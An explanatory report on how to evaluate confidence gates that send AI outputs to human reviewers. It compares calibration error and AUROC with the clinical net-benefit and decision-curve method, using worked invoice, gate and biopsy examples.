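# Judging confidence-gated human review of AI by net benefit instead of calibration error

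## What is a confidence gate, and what does calibration error say about it?

A confidence gate is a rule that sends an AI system's output to a person for review when the system's confidence in it falls below a set level. Other outputs take effect without review. An output can be an answer, a prediction or a proposed action, and is assumed here to be either right or wrong. Operators use confidence gates because reviewing every output is expensive, reviewing none lets every mistake through, and confidence scores often give some indication of which outputs are wrong.

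Researchers often judge the scores behind a gate by calibration error, which measures how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy. Net benefit, a measure from clinical statistics, instead weighs the errors caught against the burden of review. It is well established in medicine, but its use on review gates is recent, and the case for it there rests mostly on theory, simulation and retrospective data.

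### How a gate works

A company's payments department might use a system that reads invoices. The system reads a total from a scanned page and assigns it a confidence of 0.84. This is below the department's cutoff of 0.90 for totals, so software holds the payment and puts the invoice in a reviewer's queue. Sending an output to a person before it takes effect is called escalation. The reviewer checks the page and accepts or corrects the total, and then the payment goes out. If the confidence had been 0.93, the payment would have gone out immediately.

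Whoever builds a gate has to decide where the score comes from and where to set the cutoff. *From extraction to action* (Filcik, 2026) describes how Microsoft produces the score in Content Understanding, its service for extracting data from documents. Microsoft trained a separate model to estimate how reliable each extracted field is, rather than using the language model's own report of its confidence, because language models tend to be overconfident about their answers. A large insurer used these scores, together with links from each value back to its place in the document, to decide which values people should review. Its review burden fell by nearly 50% compared with its previous systems. Filcik credits this to calibrating the scores on representative documents, and warns against looking for a single magic threshold.

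The nearly 50% figure measures workload, though, and any operator can halve a gate's workload by lowering the cutoff far enough. The figure is informative only alongside the number of wrong values that went through unreviewed before and after.

Microsoft's *Best practices for Azure Content Understanding in Foundry Tools* suggests a cutoff of 0.90 or more for critical fields such as a total amount or a contract's termination date, 0.80 for important ones such as a vendor's name, and 0.70 for comments and notes. It describes these values as illustrations and tells users to find their own by experiment. Microsoft's *Azure Content Understanding GPT-5 Series Guide* (2026) adds that the distribution of scores can differ by field type. It advises users to set a cutoff for each field and to recalibrate the cutoffs whenever they switch models.

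*Agentic AI for Child Welfare Intake and Early Risk Identification* (Saha, Patra and Muthu, 2026) describes a prototype that uses the same practice where much more is at stake. A chain of AI agents takes in a report about a child, scores the risk, and checks the data for gaps and the assessment for bias. Each agent attaches a confidence to its work, and if that confidence is below a cutoff, the workflow halts and the case goes to a human. The lowest cutoff is 0.60, for the agent that reads the initial report in a low-risk case. That agent's cutoff rises to 0.90 in a critical case, and the agent that checks for bias has a cutoff of 0.95 at every risk level.

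Saha and colleagues say they chose these numbers to demonstrate the mechanism and did not derive them from testing or expert consensus. They ran the prototype on a little over 30 synthetic scenarios, with no caseworkers involved, and counted a run as a success if the workflow took the expected steps. The results are decent evidence that a low score stops the workflow, but they provide no evidence that 0.85 is a better cutoff than 0.75.

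Both sets of cutoffs rise with the stakes, which is surely right. If a mistake would be very serious, it makes sense to have a person look even when a mistake is unlikely. But the operator also needs a specific cutoff and a way to find out whether the gate does any good at that cutoff.

*The Clinician's Veto* (2026) argues that AI systems that prescribe medication on their own should use calibrated confidence thresholds as their safety gate. No clinician takes part in the initial decision, so the confidence estimate alone determines whether a clinician ever sees the case.

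### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, uses the weather forecast as an example: if a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. The same goes for a classifier. Collect ten outputs to which it gave a confidence of 0.7. If seven are right, the classifier is calibrated at that level, and if only four are right, it is not. Full calibration requires the match at every level of confidence. Writing *q* for the confidence, the condition is

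$$P(\text{output is right} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

This property lets an operator read a score as a probability. According to Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, a confidence of 0.95 means that the prediction is likely correct 19 times out of 20. This is true only to the extent that the scores are calibrated on the operator's own documents. When they are, the error probability, *r*, which is the chance that a given output is wrong, equals one minus the confidence, so a confidence of 0.95 means an error probability of 0.05.

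Real scores never match perfectly, so researchers need a measure of how far off they are. The usual one is the expected calibration error, or ECE. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) set out the version now in general use and credited it to work by Naeini and colleagues from 2015. To compute it, sort the outputs into groups, called bins, by their confidence. In each bin, take the average confidence and the share of outputs that were right, and note the gap between the two. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of all outputs:

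$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of outputs, *M* is the number of bins, and |*B*ₘ| is the number of outputs in bin *m*. The terms acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a system has produced 100 outputs, all with confidences above 0.4, and someone has checked every one of them. With bins 0.2 wide, three bins have anything in them:

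| Confidence range | Outputs | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.90 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.08, which means that stated confidence differs from observed accuracy by eight percentage points on average. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that without the weights, a bin with a handful of outputs would count as much as a bin with thousands. In the same passage, the textbook recommends that risk-averse people use the maximum calibration error instead, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.20.

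In this table, the system is overconfident in the top and bottom bins and underconfident in the middle one. The calibration error formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The difference matters at a gate because overconfidence puts wrong outputs above the cutoff, while underconfidence sends correct outputs to reviewers.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If the same 100 outputs go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.80, the accuracy is 0.78, and the ECE drops to 0.02, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Pavlovic lists this sensitivity among the best-known weaknesses of ECE and notes that researchers still use the measure widely. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, advises reporting ECE with a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence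 and so shows where confidence is too high or too low.

Fan and colleagues also consider calibration particularly relevant where confidence triggers escalation to a clinician. But an operator who asks for the ECE of a gate's scores is asking for more than most evaluations provide. The review cites a count of 519 evaluations of language models in health care, of which 95.4% used accuracy as the main measure and 1.2% assessed calibration and uncertainty.

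### A gate judged by its calibration

In *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction*, Chhetri, Baitullah and Das (2026) trained models to sort Texas crash records into three classes of severity, intending to pass the uncertain records to people. One model combined a record's structured fields with the police officer's narrative. They recalibrated its probabilities by temperature scaling, which uses a single number to soften or sharpen all of a model's probabilities. ECE fell from 0.089 to 0.033, but no predicted class changed. They conclude that the main value of calibration is operational, because it makes confidence more reliable for deciding which records to hand over.

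They then held back the least confident fifth of the test set, 144 of 718 records. The average cost of misclassification on the remaining records, measured on a scale the researchers had defined themselves, fell from 0.675 to 0.601. This is encouraging, but removing the hard cases from any test set makes the rest look better. The experiment also assigned no outcomes to the records it held back, so it doesn't show whether reviewers would have got them right or what their time would have cost.

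Among the six models in the study's main results that worked from narratives with the outcome-revealing words masked, a small language model called DistilBERT had both the lowest ECE, 0.024, and the highest misclassification cost, 0.937. This can happen because a model that is often wrong is still well calibrated if its confidence is suitably low. ECE measures whether the scores can be read as probabilities, not how good the predictions are.

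The ECE formula also leaves out the cutoff, which is the bigger gap when judging a gate. Two gates that apply cutoffs of 0.60 and 0.95 to the same set of scores have identical ECE, even though they will send very different numbers of outputs to reviewers and let very different numbers of errors through.

### Ranking ability

A gate also needs scores that rank wrong outputs below right ones, so that the cutoff can catch the wrong ones. The common measure of this ranking ability is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for scores that carry no information and 1 for scores that place every right output above every wrong one.

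Suppose three right outputs have confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70, and two wrong ones have 0.90 and 0.60. The right output has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong output, so AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. In the other two pairs, the wrong output at 0.90 scores above the right ones at 0.80 and 0.70. A gate with a cutoff of 0.85 would release that wrong output and escalate those two right ones.

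AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting 0.2 from all five confidences leaves it unchanged, although the new scores mean something quite different as probabilities. Microsoft uses AUROC for its document service. When it replaced its scoring method in August 2026, it reported AUROC improvements of about 9% with one underlying language model and 14% with another. It also told customers to avoid the smallest models where confidence matters, because those models produced significantly worse scores.

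AUROC is more relevant to a gate than ECE because it measures how well confidence separates wrong outputs from right ones. But like ECE, it doesn't show how the gate performs at the one cutoff an operator uses, because it summarizes the ordering across all possible cutoffs. Neither measure accounts for a reviewer's time or the consequences of a mistake.

### Reviewing everything and reviewing nothing

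An operator can send every output to a reviewer or release every output without review, and neither policy needs a confidence score. The first is the same as a gate with a cutoff so high that no output passes, and the second is the same as a gate with a cutoff so low that every output passes.

When reviewing takes little effort and mistakes are severe, people should review everything. When mistakes are rare and easy to correct, they should probably review nothing. Clinical researchers have long compared their prediction models against these two strategies, which Fan and colleagues call by their conventional names, treat-all and treat-none. *Cite What You Explore* (2026), a paper on predicting disease with language models, applies the comparison to review. In that paper, a positive prediction refers the patient for follow-up, reviewing every patient is the reference strategy, and reviewing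 none has a net benefit of zero.

A gate takes resources to build and maintain, so it is worth using only if it outperforms the better of these two policies in the case at hand, since the operator could adopt that policy without a gate.

### The running example

This report uses one invented example throughout, with round figures. An AI system produces 10,000 outputs, and 500 of them are wrong. The review cost, *c*, is 5 euros for a person to check one output. The error loss, *L*, is 100 euros for each wrong output that takes effect. The example first assumes that reviewers correct every wrong output they see and leave the right ones alone. This assumption overstates reviewers' accuracy and will be dropped later.

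Suppose someone offers the operator of this system a confidence gate and reports its ECE and AUROC. Even if both figures are excellent, the operator still has to choose between installing the gate, paying people to check all 10,000 outputs, and checking none. The operator needs a measurement that shows whether the gate is worth running.

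## Why can a gate with low calibration error be useless?

A gate helps if the outputs it sends to reviewers are wrong unusually often. A low ECE doesn't guarantee this. It is easy to build three gates for the running example that all have fairly low ECEs, even though only the one with the highest ECE catches any mistakes.

### Three gates

All three gates score the same 10,000 outputs, 500 of which are wrong. Each gate escalates outputs with an error probability above 5% (confidence below 0.95). At 5%, the expected loss from releasing an output (5% of 100 euros) equals the 5 euros that a review costs.

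Gate B gives every output an error probability of 5%. Since 5% of the outputs are wrong, its confidence of 0.95 matches its accuracy and its ECE is 0. But it can't separate wrong outputs from correct ones, so it releases everything with the cutoff at 5% and escalates everything with the cutoff at 4%.

Gate A splits the outputs into two groups. It gives an error probability of 40% to a risky group of 2,000 outputs, of which 350 are wrong, and 1% to a safe group of 8,000, of which 150 are wrong. Both numbers are off. The actual error rate is 17.5% in the risky group and 1.875% in the safe group, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.225 and 0.00875:

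$$\text{ECE}_A = 0.2 \times 0.225 + 0.8 \times 0.00875 = 0.045 + 0.007 = 0.052$$

Gate C finds the same two groups but gives the risky one an error probability of 4% instead of 40%. Its confidence there is 0.96 against an accuracy of 0.825, a gap of 0.135:

$$\text{ECE}_C = 0.2 \times 0.135 + 0.8 \times 0.00875 = 0.027 + 0.007 = 0.034$$

| Gate | Error probability given to risky group | Error probability given to safe group | ECE | Outputs escalated | Wrong outputs escalated |
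|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1% | 0.052 | 2,000 | 350 |
| B | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4% | 1% | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |

Gate A escalates a fifth of the outputs to reviewers, and that fifth contains 70% of the errors. Gates B and C escalate nothing. Someone choosing by ECE would rank B first, C second and A last.

Unlike gate B, gate C can be fixed by changing its cutoff. If its operator lowered the cutoff to 3%, the gate would escalate the same 2,000 outputs as gate A.

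Real models can behave somewhat like gate C. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compared two models on cases of blistering disease of the mouth. ECE was 0.083 for Gemini Pro 3 and 0.251 for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude labeled 18 of its 200 answers low-confidence, and Gemini labeled none. A gate that escalated low-confidence answers would have sent reviewers none of Gemini's answers, even though Gemini was better calibrated. But these counts don't establish that Claude's 18 answers were the ones worth checking.

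### What the ECE formula leaves out

ECE doesn't measure whether confidence separates wrong outputs from right ones. Anyone can build gate B for any system by measuring the overall error rate and attaching it to every output. The ECE will stay near zero as long as that error rate holds.

Less extreme cases are fairly common. *Chinese Decision* (2026) presents a family of language models in three sizes. The largest had the highest ECE but was the best at deferring decisions by a confidence threshold. When each model withheld the least confident fifth of its hard decisions, the largest got 94.72% of the rest right, against 93.24% and 92.53% for the smaller two. It led partly because it was more accurate, but it also ranked its own errors better after an adjustment for accuracy. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (Yu, Collaco and colleagues, 2026), a model with an ECE of only 0.029 made 222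 errors in 1,000 predictions, and 141 of those errors passed the gate.

ECE also averages over the whole range of confidence, while a gate's decision depends only on which side of a single cutoff an output falls. Gate A's 40% is too high by 22.5 percentage points, but the true figure of 17.5% is also above the cutoff, so the error does no harm. Gate C's 4% is too low by only 13.5 points, but that error puts the whole risky group on the wrong side of the cutoff. Perfect recalibration would reduce both ECEs to zero, but it would change only gate C's decisions, turning it into a working gate. Calibration near the cutoff therefore does matter.

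ECE makes this worse by weighting each confidence bin by its share of the outputs. A reasonably accurate system may have most of its outputs far above the cutoff, so its ECE mostly measures calibration on outputs that no sensible gate would escalate.

Opposite errors can cancel within a bin and even hide a gate that is worse than useless. Suppose a gate gets the two groups backwards, assigning an error probability of 1% to the risky group and 6% to the safe one, so its confidences are 0.99 and 0.94. With ten equal bins, both fall in the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.94 = 0.95. The accuracy in that bin is also 0.95, so the ECE is 0. At a cutoff of 5%, this gate sends reviewers the 8,000 safe outputs and releases the 2,000 risky ones. Finer bins that separate the groups would reveal the problem, with an ECE of 0.066.

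Finally, the ECE formula contains no costs. If a mistake in the running example cost 10 euros instead of 100, gate A would spend 10,000 euros on reviews to avoid 3,500 euros of losses, and its ECE would still be 0.052.

### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Gates A and B show that calibration and ranking ability are separate properties. Psychologists call the first metacognitive calibration and the second metacognitive sensitivity, and Li and Steyvers (2025) apply both terms to AI advice in *Beyond Accuracy*. Developers can often improve calibration after training by rescaling the scores, but improving sensitivity typically means changing the model or its training.

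Li and Steyvers first work out what an ideal decision-maker would do when they have their own answer and see the AI's answer and confidence. This person would keep their own answer when the AI's confidence is below a switch point and adopt the AI's answer otherwise. The switch point is the confidence at which the AI is right exactly as often as the person. This rule is a confidence gate with the person's own judgment as the fallback.

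When the person is equally sure of every answer, the accuracy of the pair depends only on the person's accuracy, the AI's accuracy and the AI's sensitivity. Calibration doesn't affect it because the model assumes that the person knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. Someone who knows that the AI is right 82.5% of the time when it says "96% sure" can decide as well as if it had said 82.5%. This assumption is generous, and it fails for an operator who sets a cutoff by taking the scores at face value.

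They then tested the effect of sensitivity with 110 people, who watched moving dots and judged which of four colors was most common. Each participant saw advice from one of five simulated assistants and could revise their answer.

| AI accuracy | AUROC of the AI's confidence | Human accuracy before advice | Human accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
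| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 0.66, better ranking alone raised people's final accuracy from 0.67 to 0.78. The assistant in the last row was wrong 45% of the time, but people did as well with it as with the best of the more accurate assistants, because they could tell from its confidence when to ignore it.

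I would not carry these numbers over to a review queue.

Participants saw the AI's confidence on every trial and then immediately learned the correct answer, so they could learn how often the AI was right at a given confidence. But reviewers behind a gate see only the escalated outputs. Still, the experiment is good evidence that ranking has value of its own when accuracy is held constant.

### What recalibration changes

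Many researchers treat good calibration as necessary for a gate. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) calls it a "core requirement for selective prediction", in which a model withholds its least confident answers. On this view, recalibrating the scores should improve the gate.

Most recalibration is monotone, meaning it changes the scores but not their order. An operator who always escalates the least confident 20% of outputs will escalate the same outputs after monotone recalibration.

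*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a model falls short of a perfect ordering, which would release every right output before any wrong one. In the running example, a perfect ordering could release 8,000 outputs with no errors. Gate A releases 8,000 with 150 errors, so its accuracy on released outputs is 0.981 instead of 1. Rescaling the scores can't close that gap, because the 150 wrong outputs have the same score as 7,850 right ones. Rabanser and Papernot trace such shortfalls to several sources, including poor ranking, and find that monotone recalibration does little to reduce them. To improve the ordering, developers need new information, such as answers from several models that they can compare.

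Rabanser and Papernot cite one earlier study that found calibration can make abstention worse and another that found temperature scaling can help. Temperature scaling isn't strictly monotone when there are more than two classes, so it can reorder outputs in theory. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), this rarely happens in practice.

By contrast, recalibration can move outputs across a fixed numerical cutoff, as with gate C. How many move depends on where the scores lie. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) builds a trust score for AI diagnoses from the model's stated confidence, the diagnosis's length, and its similarity to the diagnosis on record. The paper's rule overrides a diagnosis that scores below 0.55, 0.65 or 0.70, depending on the model's rating of how transparent its own reasoning is. No clinician overrode a diagnosis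 in the study, and a live gate wouldn't have the recorded diagnosis to compare against.

The supplement to a related study, which uses a score of the same name and the same three cutoffs, compares the rule before and after recalibration. For one small model, recalibration cut ECE from 0.024 to 0.007, but the override rate at the 0.65 cutoff barely changed, going from 3.49% to 3.57%. Moving the cutoff had a much larger effect. In the same supplement, raising it from 0.645 to 0.655 increased the override rate from 1% to 5% of diagnoses, multiplying the reviewers' workload by five. The comparison of the rule before and after recalibration covers only the number of overrides, so it doesn't show whether the rule overrode the same diagnoses both times or whether those diagnoses were wrong.

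In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) did measure errors. The task was to mark blood vessels in retinal photographs, pixel by pixel, and to defer uncertain pixels to a person. Maganti compared two ways of estimating uncertainty. One runs the network 30 times, randomly switching off parts of it each time, and the other runs it on six rotated or flipped copies of the image. In both, uncertainty is high where the runs disagree.

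Both methods had an ECE of 0.035, but the AUROC for spotting wrong pixels was 0.722 with the random switching and 0.881 with the rotated copies. Deferring 25% of the pixels in every image cut the error rate among the remaining pixels by 42.4% with the random switching and by 79.5% with the rotated copies. Temperature scaling slightly worsened both ECEs and left both AUROCs unchanged.

This is a clean demonstration, but the main test set had only 20 images. Also, the ECE described the model's vessel probabilities, while the deferral rule used a separate measure of disagreement between runs, so it isn't surprising that recalibrating the probabilities didn't change the ranking. An operator can easily make the same mistake by reporting the calibration of one score and running the gate on another.

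### Ranking measures and risk-coverage curves

Judging gates by AUROC instead of calibration error would expose gate B, whose AUROC is 0.5, but it wouldn't distinguish gate A from gate C. Both have an AUROC of about 0.76, although one catches 350 errors at the 5% cutoff and the other catches none. Pairing each of the 9,500 right outputs with each of the 500 wrong ones gives 4.75 million pairs. In 2,747,500 of them, the right output is in the safe group and the wrong one is in the risky group, so the order is correct. Another 1,755,000 pairs are ties and count half, so the AUROC is 3,625,000 / 4,750,000 for both gates.

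A risk-coverage curve gives more detail. It plots risk, the error rate among the outputs the gate releases, against coverage, the share of outputs it releases, as the gate releases outputs in order of confidence, starting with the highest. Gate A has a risk of 5% at full coverage and 1.875% at 80% coverage. Gate B's risk is 5% at every level of coverage because it can only escalate at random. Gate C has the same curve as gate A because the curve depends only on the order of the outputs, not on the operator's cutoff.

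*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports points on such a curve for 1,218 test prompts. The model's error rate was 7.31% over all its answers and 2.56% over the most confident 80%. The most confident 35% contained no errors. The model got 89 answers wrong, and 64 of those were among the 243 least confident. A reviewer who checked those 243 would find about one error in every four answers.

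Whether that is a good use of the reviewer's time depends on how much an error costs relative to a check, which the curve doesn't show. If an error costs a hundred times as much, the time is well spent, and the reviewer should probably check further down the list. If it costs only twice as much, the time is wasted. The curve shows the available trade-offs, but the operator still has to choose one.

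Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC). This makes models easy to compare but brings back the problem of averaging, because an operator who can review only 5% of outputs gets a figure that also reflects what would happen if people reviewed 90%. Rabanser and Papernot note that the closely related area under the accuracy-coverage curve favors models that are already accurate before they withhold anything. Using AUROC instead removes that bias, but it can rank models differently than the area does.

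A summary measure can mislead even for models in clinical use. MGRI's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* describes a comparison of two cancer-screening algorithms that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. The algorithm with better performance metrics was less safe under the strictest safety requirements.

### Judging an estimate by its quality or by its use

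This dispute predates the current interest in gates for language models. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, 2024) described two schools of thought. One judges the quality of the uncertainty estimate itself, with measures such as ECE, while the other judges how useful the estimate is, with measures such as AURC or the AUROC for detecting errors.

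Konuk and colleagues sided with usefulness but thought that its usual measures missed something important: what happens to the cases that the model hands over. AURC counts only the errors among released cases. If the ranking is any good, that error rate keeps falling as the model withholds more, so the model looks best when it answers almost nothing. Konuk and colleagues proposed counting everyone's errors:

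$$\text{joint risk}(\tau) = R_m(\tau) + R_h(\tau)$$

Here *τ* is the coverage, *R*ₘ is the share of all cases that the model keeps and gets wrong, and *R*ₕ is the share of all cases that the doctors receive and get wrong.

The researchers tested this on ultrasound images of ovarian tumors from 3,652 patients at 20 centers. Sixty-six doctors had already assessed the images, giving about 14 assessments per examination, so the researchers could look up what a doctor would have said about any case the model referred. The model and doctors together outperformed either alone, but past a certain referral rate, sending more cases to doctors made the results worse. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the combination improved the F1 score, which balances missed tumors against false alarms, by about 4% while using 75% less of the doctors' time.

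Konuk and colleagues also give an example where the two schools disagree. They argue that a model with temperature scaling looked poor on the standard measures but outperformed the other six methods when it supported doctors. I find this less convincing than the rest of the paper.

The model's ECE of 0.053 was mediocre, ranking fifth of the seven. The in-domain test set had only 278 patients, and the proposed summary measure gave the methods nearly equal scores. The joint curve is better supported by its logic than by these results, because a patient whom the model refers still needs a diagnosis.

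One of the conference's reviewers objected that the curve requires a human assessment of every case in the test set, which most studies don't have. Another asked why anyone would summarize the curve by an area instead of comparing systems at their best operating points. Konuk and colleagues wrote, in reply to a different question, that a model can have "terrible calibration yet a good uncertainty estimation".

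The joint curve still leaves out the cost of the doctors' time. Konuk and colleagues expect hospital administrators to consider available staff when they read the curve. With perfect reviewers, as in the running example, joint risk would be lowest when people checked all 10,000 outputs, whether a check cost 5 euros or 500.

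## What does net benefit measure in medicine?

Doctors often decide whether to treat or test someone who may not be ill. Net benefit measures the good that a rule for making this decision does across a group of patients, minus the harm to those who didn't need the intervention. It grew out of the question of how probable a disease must be before treating a single patient is worthwhile.

### The threshold approach

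In 1975, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer described how a doctor should decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Treatment helps a patient who has the disease and harms one who doesn't, so the doctor should treat if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. The probability of disease at which the two are equal is called the threshold probability, *p*ₜ.

The threshold can be very low or very high. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill and quick action matters. They want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

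Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the calculation using the values of four outcomes. A patient with the disease has an outcome worth *U*₁ with treatment and *U*₃ without it. For a patient without the disease, the values are *U*₂ with treatment and *U*₄ without it. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected values of the two choices are

$$\text{treat: } pU_1 + (1-p)U_2 \qquad\qquad \text{don't treat: } pU_3 + (1-p)U_4$$

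Let *B* = *U*₁ − *U*₃ be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and *H* = *U*₄ − *U*₂ the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treating is better when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*. At the threshold the two sides are equal, which gives

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{H}{B} \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_t = \frac{H}{B+H}$$

The odds at the threshold therefore equal the harm of needless treatment divided by the benefit of needed treatment. A 10% threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, so a doctor who uses it considers a missed case nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

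In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) repeat values from an earlier study of colorectal cancer. Missing a cancer scores −100, detecting one −11, intervening on a healthy person −1, and leaving a healthy person alone 0. The benefit of detecting a cancer rather than missing it is therefore 89, and the harm of intervening on a healthy person is 1, so the threshold is 1/(89 + 1), or about 1.1%.

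Pauker and Kassirer later added the option of a further test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they derived two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them.

Djulbegovic and colleagues write that clinicians haven't used the threshold model widely, because its thresholds have often seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. Researchers who evaluate a prediction model can avoid part of this problem by asking doctors for a threshold, without first assigning values to all four outcomes.

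### The net benefit formula

In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin used the threshold at which a patient would choose treatment to infer how the patient weighs the two kinds of error.

Suppose doctors apply a model to *n* patients and treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least *p*ₜ. Of the patients they treat, those with the disease are true positives (TP) and those without it are false positives (FP). Compared with treating nobody, the total gain is TP × *B* − FP × *H*. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) traces this way of scoring predictions to Charles Sanders Peirce, who published it in 1884.

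It is hard to put a number on *B* or *H* alone, but the formula needs only their ratio. Dividing the total gain by *n* and by *B*, and then replacing *H*/*B* with the odds at the threshold, gives

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{TP}}{n} - \frac{\text{FP}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The threshold determines both whom the doctors treat and how much each needless treatment counts. Missed cases have no separate term, but each one lowers the number of true positives by one.

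Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016) point out in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* that the formula is valid only if the threshold reflects the benefits and harms. The formula also assumes that treatment benefits everyone with the disease equally and harms everyone without the disease equally, whatever their predicted risk.

### A biopsy example

Suppose 1,000 patients might have a cancer that only a biopsy can confirm, and 100 of them do. Their doctors would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer, so the threshold is 10% and a needless biopsy counts for one ninth of a cancer found. A model flags 300 patients as having a risk of 10% or more, and 90 of them have cancer. The other 210 would have a needless biopsy:

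$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{90}{1{,}000} - \frac{210}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{9} = 0.090 - 0.023 = 0.067$$

Biopsying everyone would find all 100 cancers but would also mean 900 unnecessary biopsies, so its net benefit is 0.1 − 0.9 × 1/9 = 0. Biopsying nobody also has a net benefit of 0, so the model is clearly better than either.

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.067 is equivalent to finding 67 cancers per 1,000 patients with no unnecessary biopsies. The maximum here is 0.1, the prevalence of the disease, which a model would reach by flagging all 100 patients with cancer and nobody else. Kerr and colleagues prefer to divide by this maximum, which puts the model at 67% of what is achievable.

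If doctors currently biopsy everyone, it may be more natural to count the biopsies they would avoid by using the model. The model spares 690 patients a needless biopsy but misses 10 cancers. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine needless biopsies, those misses offset 90 of the 690. The model is therefore as good as a policy that avoids 600 needless biopsies and misses no cancers.

Net benefit can also account for the burden of using the model. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, describe a model that requires an MRI scan. If investigators would do at most 30 scans to find one cancer, even if the scan were perfect, they should subtract 1/30, or 0.033, from the model's net benefit. In the example above, that would halve the net benefit.

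### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability. It normally has a line for each model, a line for treat-all and a flat line at zero for treat-none. The table extends the biopsy example to three more thresholds, with invented counts for a well-calibrated model:

| Threshold | Weight of a needless biopsy | Patients flagged | Cancers among them | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of biopsying everyone |
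|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1/49 | 450 | 97 | 0.090 | 0.082 |
| 5% | 1/19 | 360 | 94 | 0.080 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 300 | 90 | 0.067 | 0 |
| 20% | 1/4 | 180 | 73 | 0.046 | −0.125 |

On a decision curve, the best strategy at a given threshold is the one with the highest line. At 2%, where a missed cancer is 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the model is only slightly better than biopsying everyone (the treat-all line). The treat-all line falls quickly as the threshold rises and crosses zero where the threshold equals the prevalence, here 10%. Above that point, biopsying everyone is worse than biopsying nobody.

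These comparisons don't require a plot. A model beats treat-none if the share of flagged patients who have the disease is above the threshold. It beats treat-all if the share of unflagged patients who have the disease is below the threshold. In the example, at a threshold of 10%, these shares are 30% and 1.4%.

Vickers and colleagues give an example in which using a marker has a lower net benefit than biopsying everyone. They imagine 100 men with raised levels of prostate-specific antigen, a protein that doctors measure to screen for prostate cancer. Twenty-five have high-grade cancer. A new blood marker is positive in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25 with high-grade cancer. At a threshold of 10%, biopsying only the men who test positive has a net benefit of 0.164, against 0.167 for biopsying everyone.

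The marker would spare 25 men a needless biopsy but miss three cancers. If a missed cancer is as bad as nine needless biopsies, the three misses are equivalent to 27 needless biopsies, which slightly outweighs the 25 avoided. At a threshold of 20%, a missed cancer is only four times as bad as a needless biopsy, and the marker is worth using. Its sensitivity (88%) and specificity (33%) are the same in both cases, so doctors can't decide whether to use it from those two figures alone.

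Decision curves are now common in medical research. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) reports that the 2006 paper had more than 1,000 citations by May 2019 and that editorials in leading journals had recommended the method. The guide also describes meetings where presenters showed a decision curve and then admitted that they didn't understand it. However, *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning* finds that research on appendicitis in children seldom reports decision curves.

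### The threshold comes first

A threshold shouldn't be chosen because the decision curve is highest there. In the table, the model's net benefit is highest at 2%, where it is 0.090, mainly because the calculation gives a needless biopsy so little weight at that threshold. The actual harm of a biopsy to the patient is the same whichever threshold is used.

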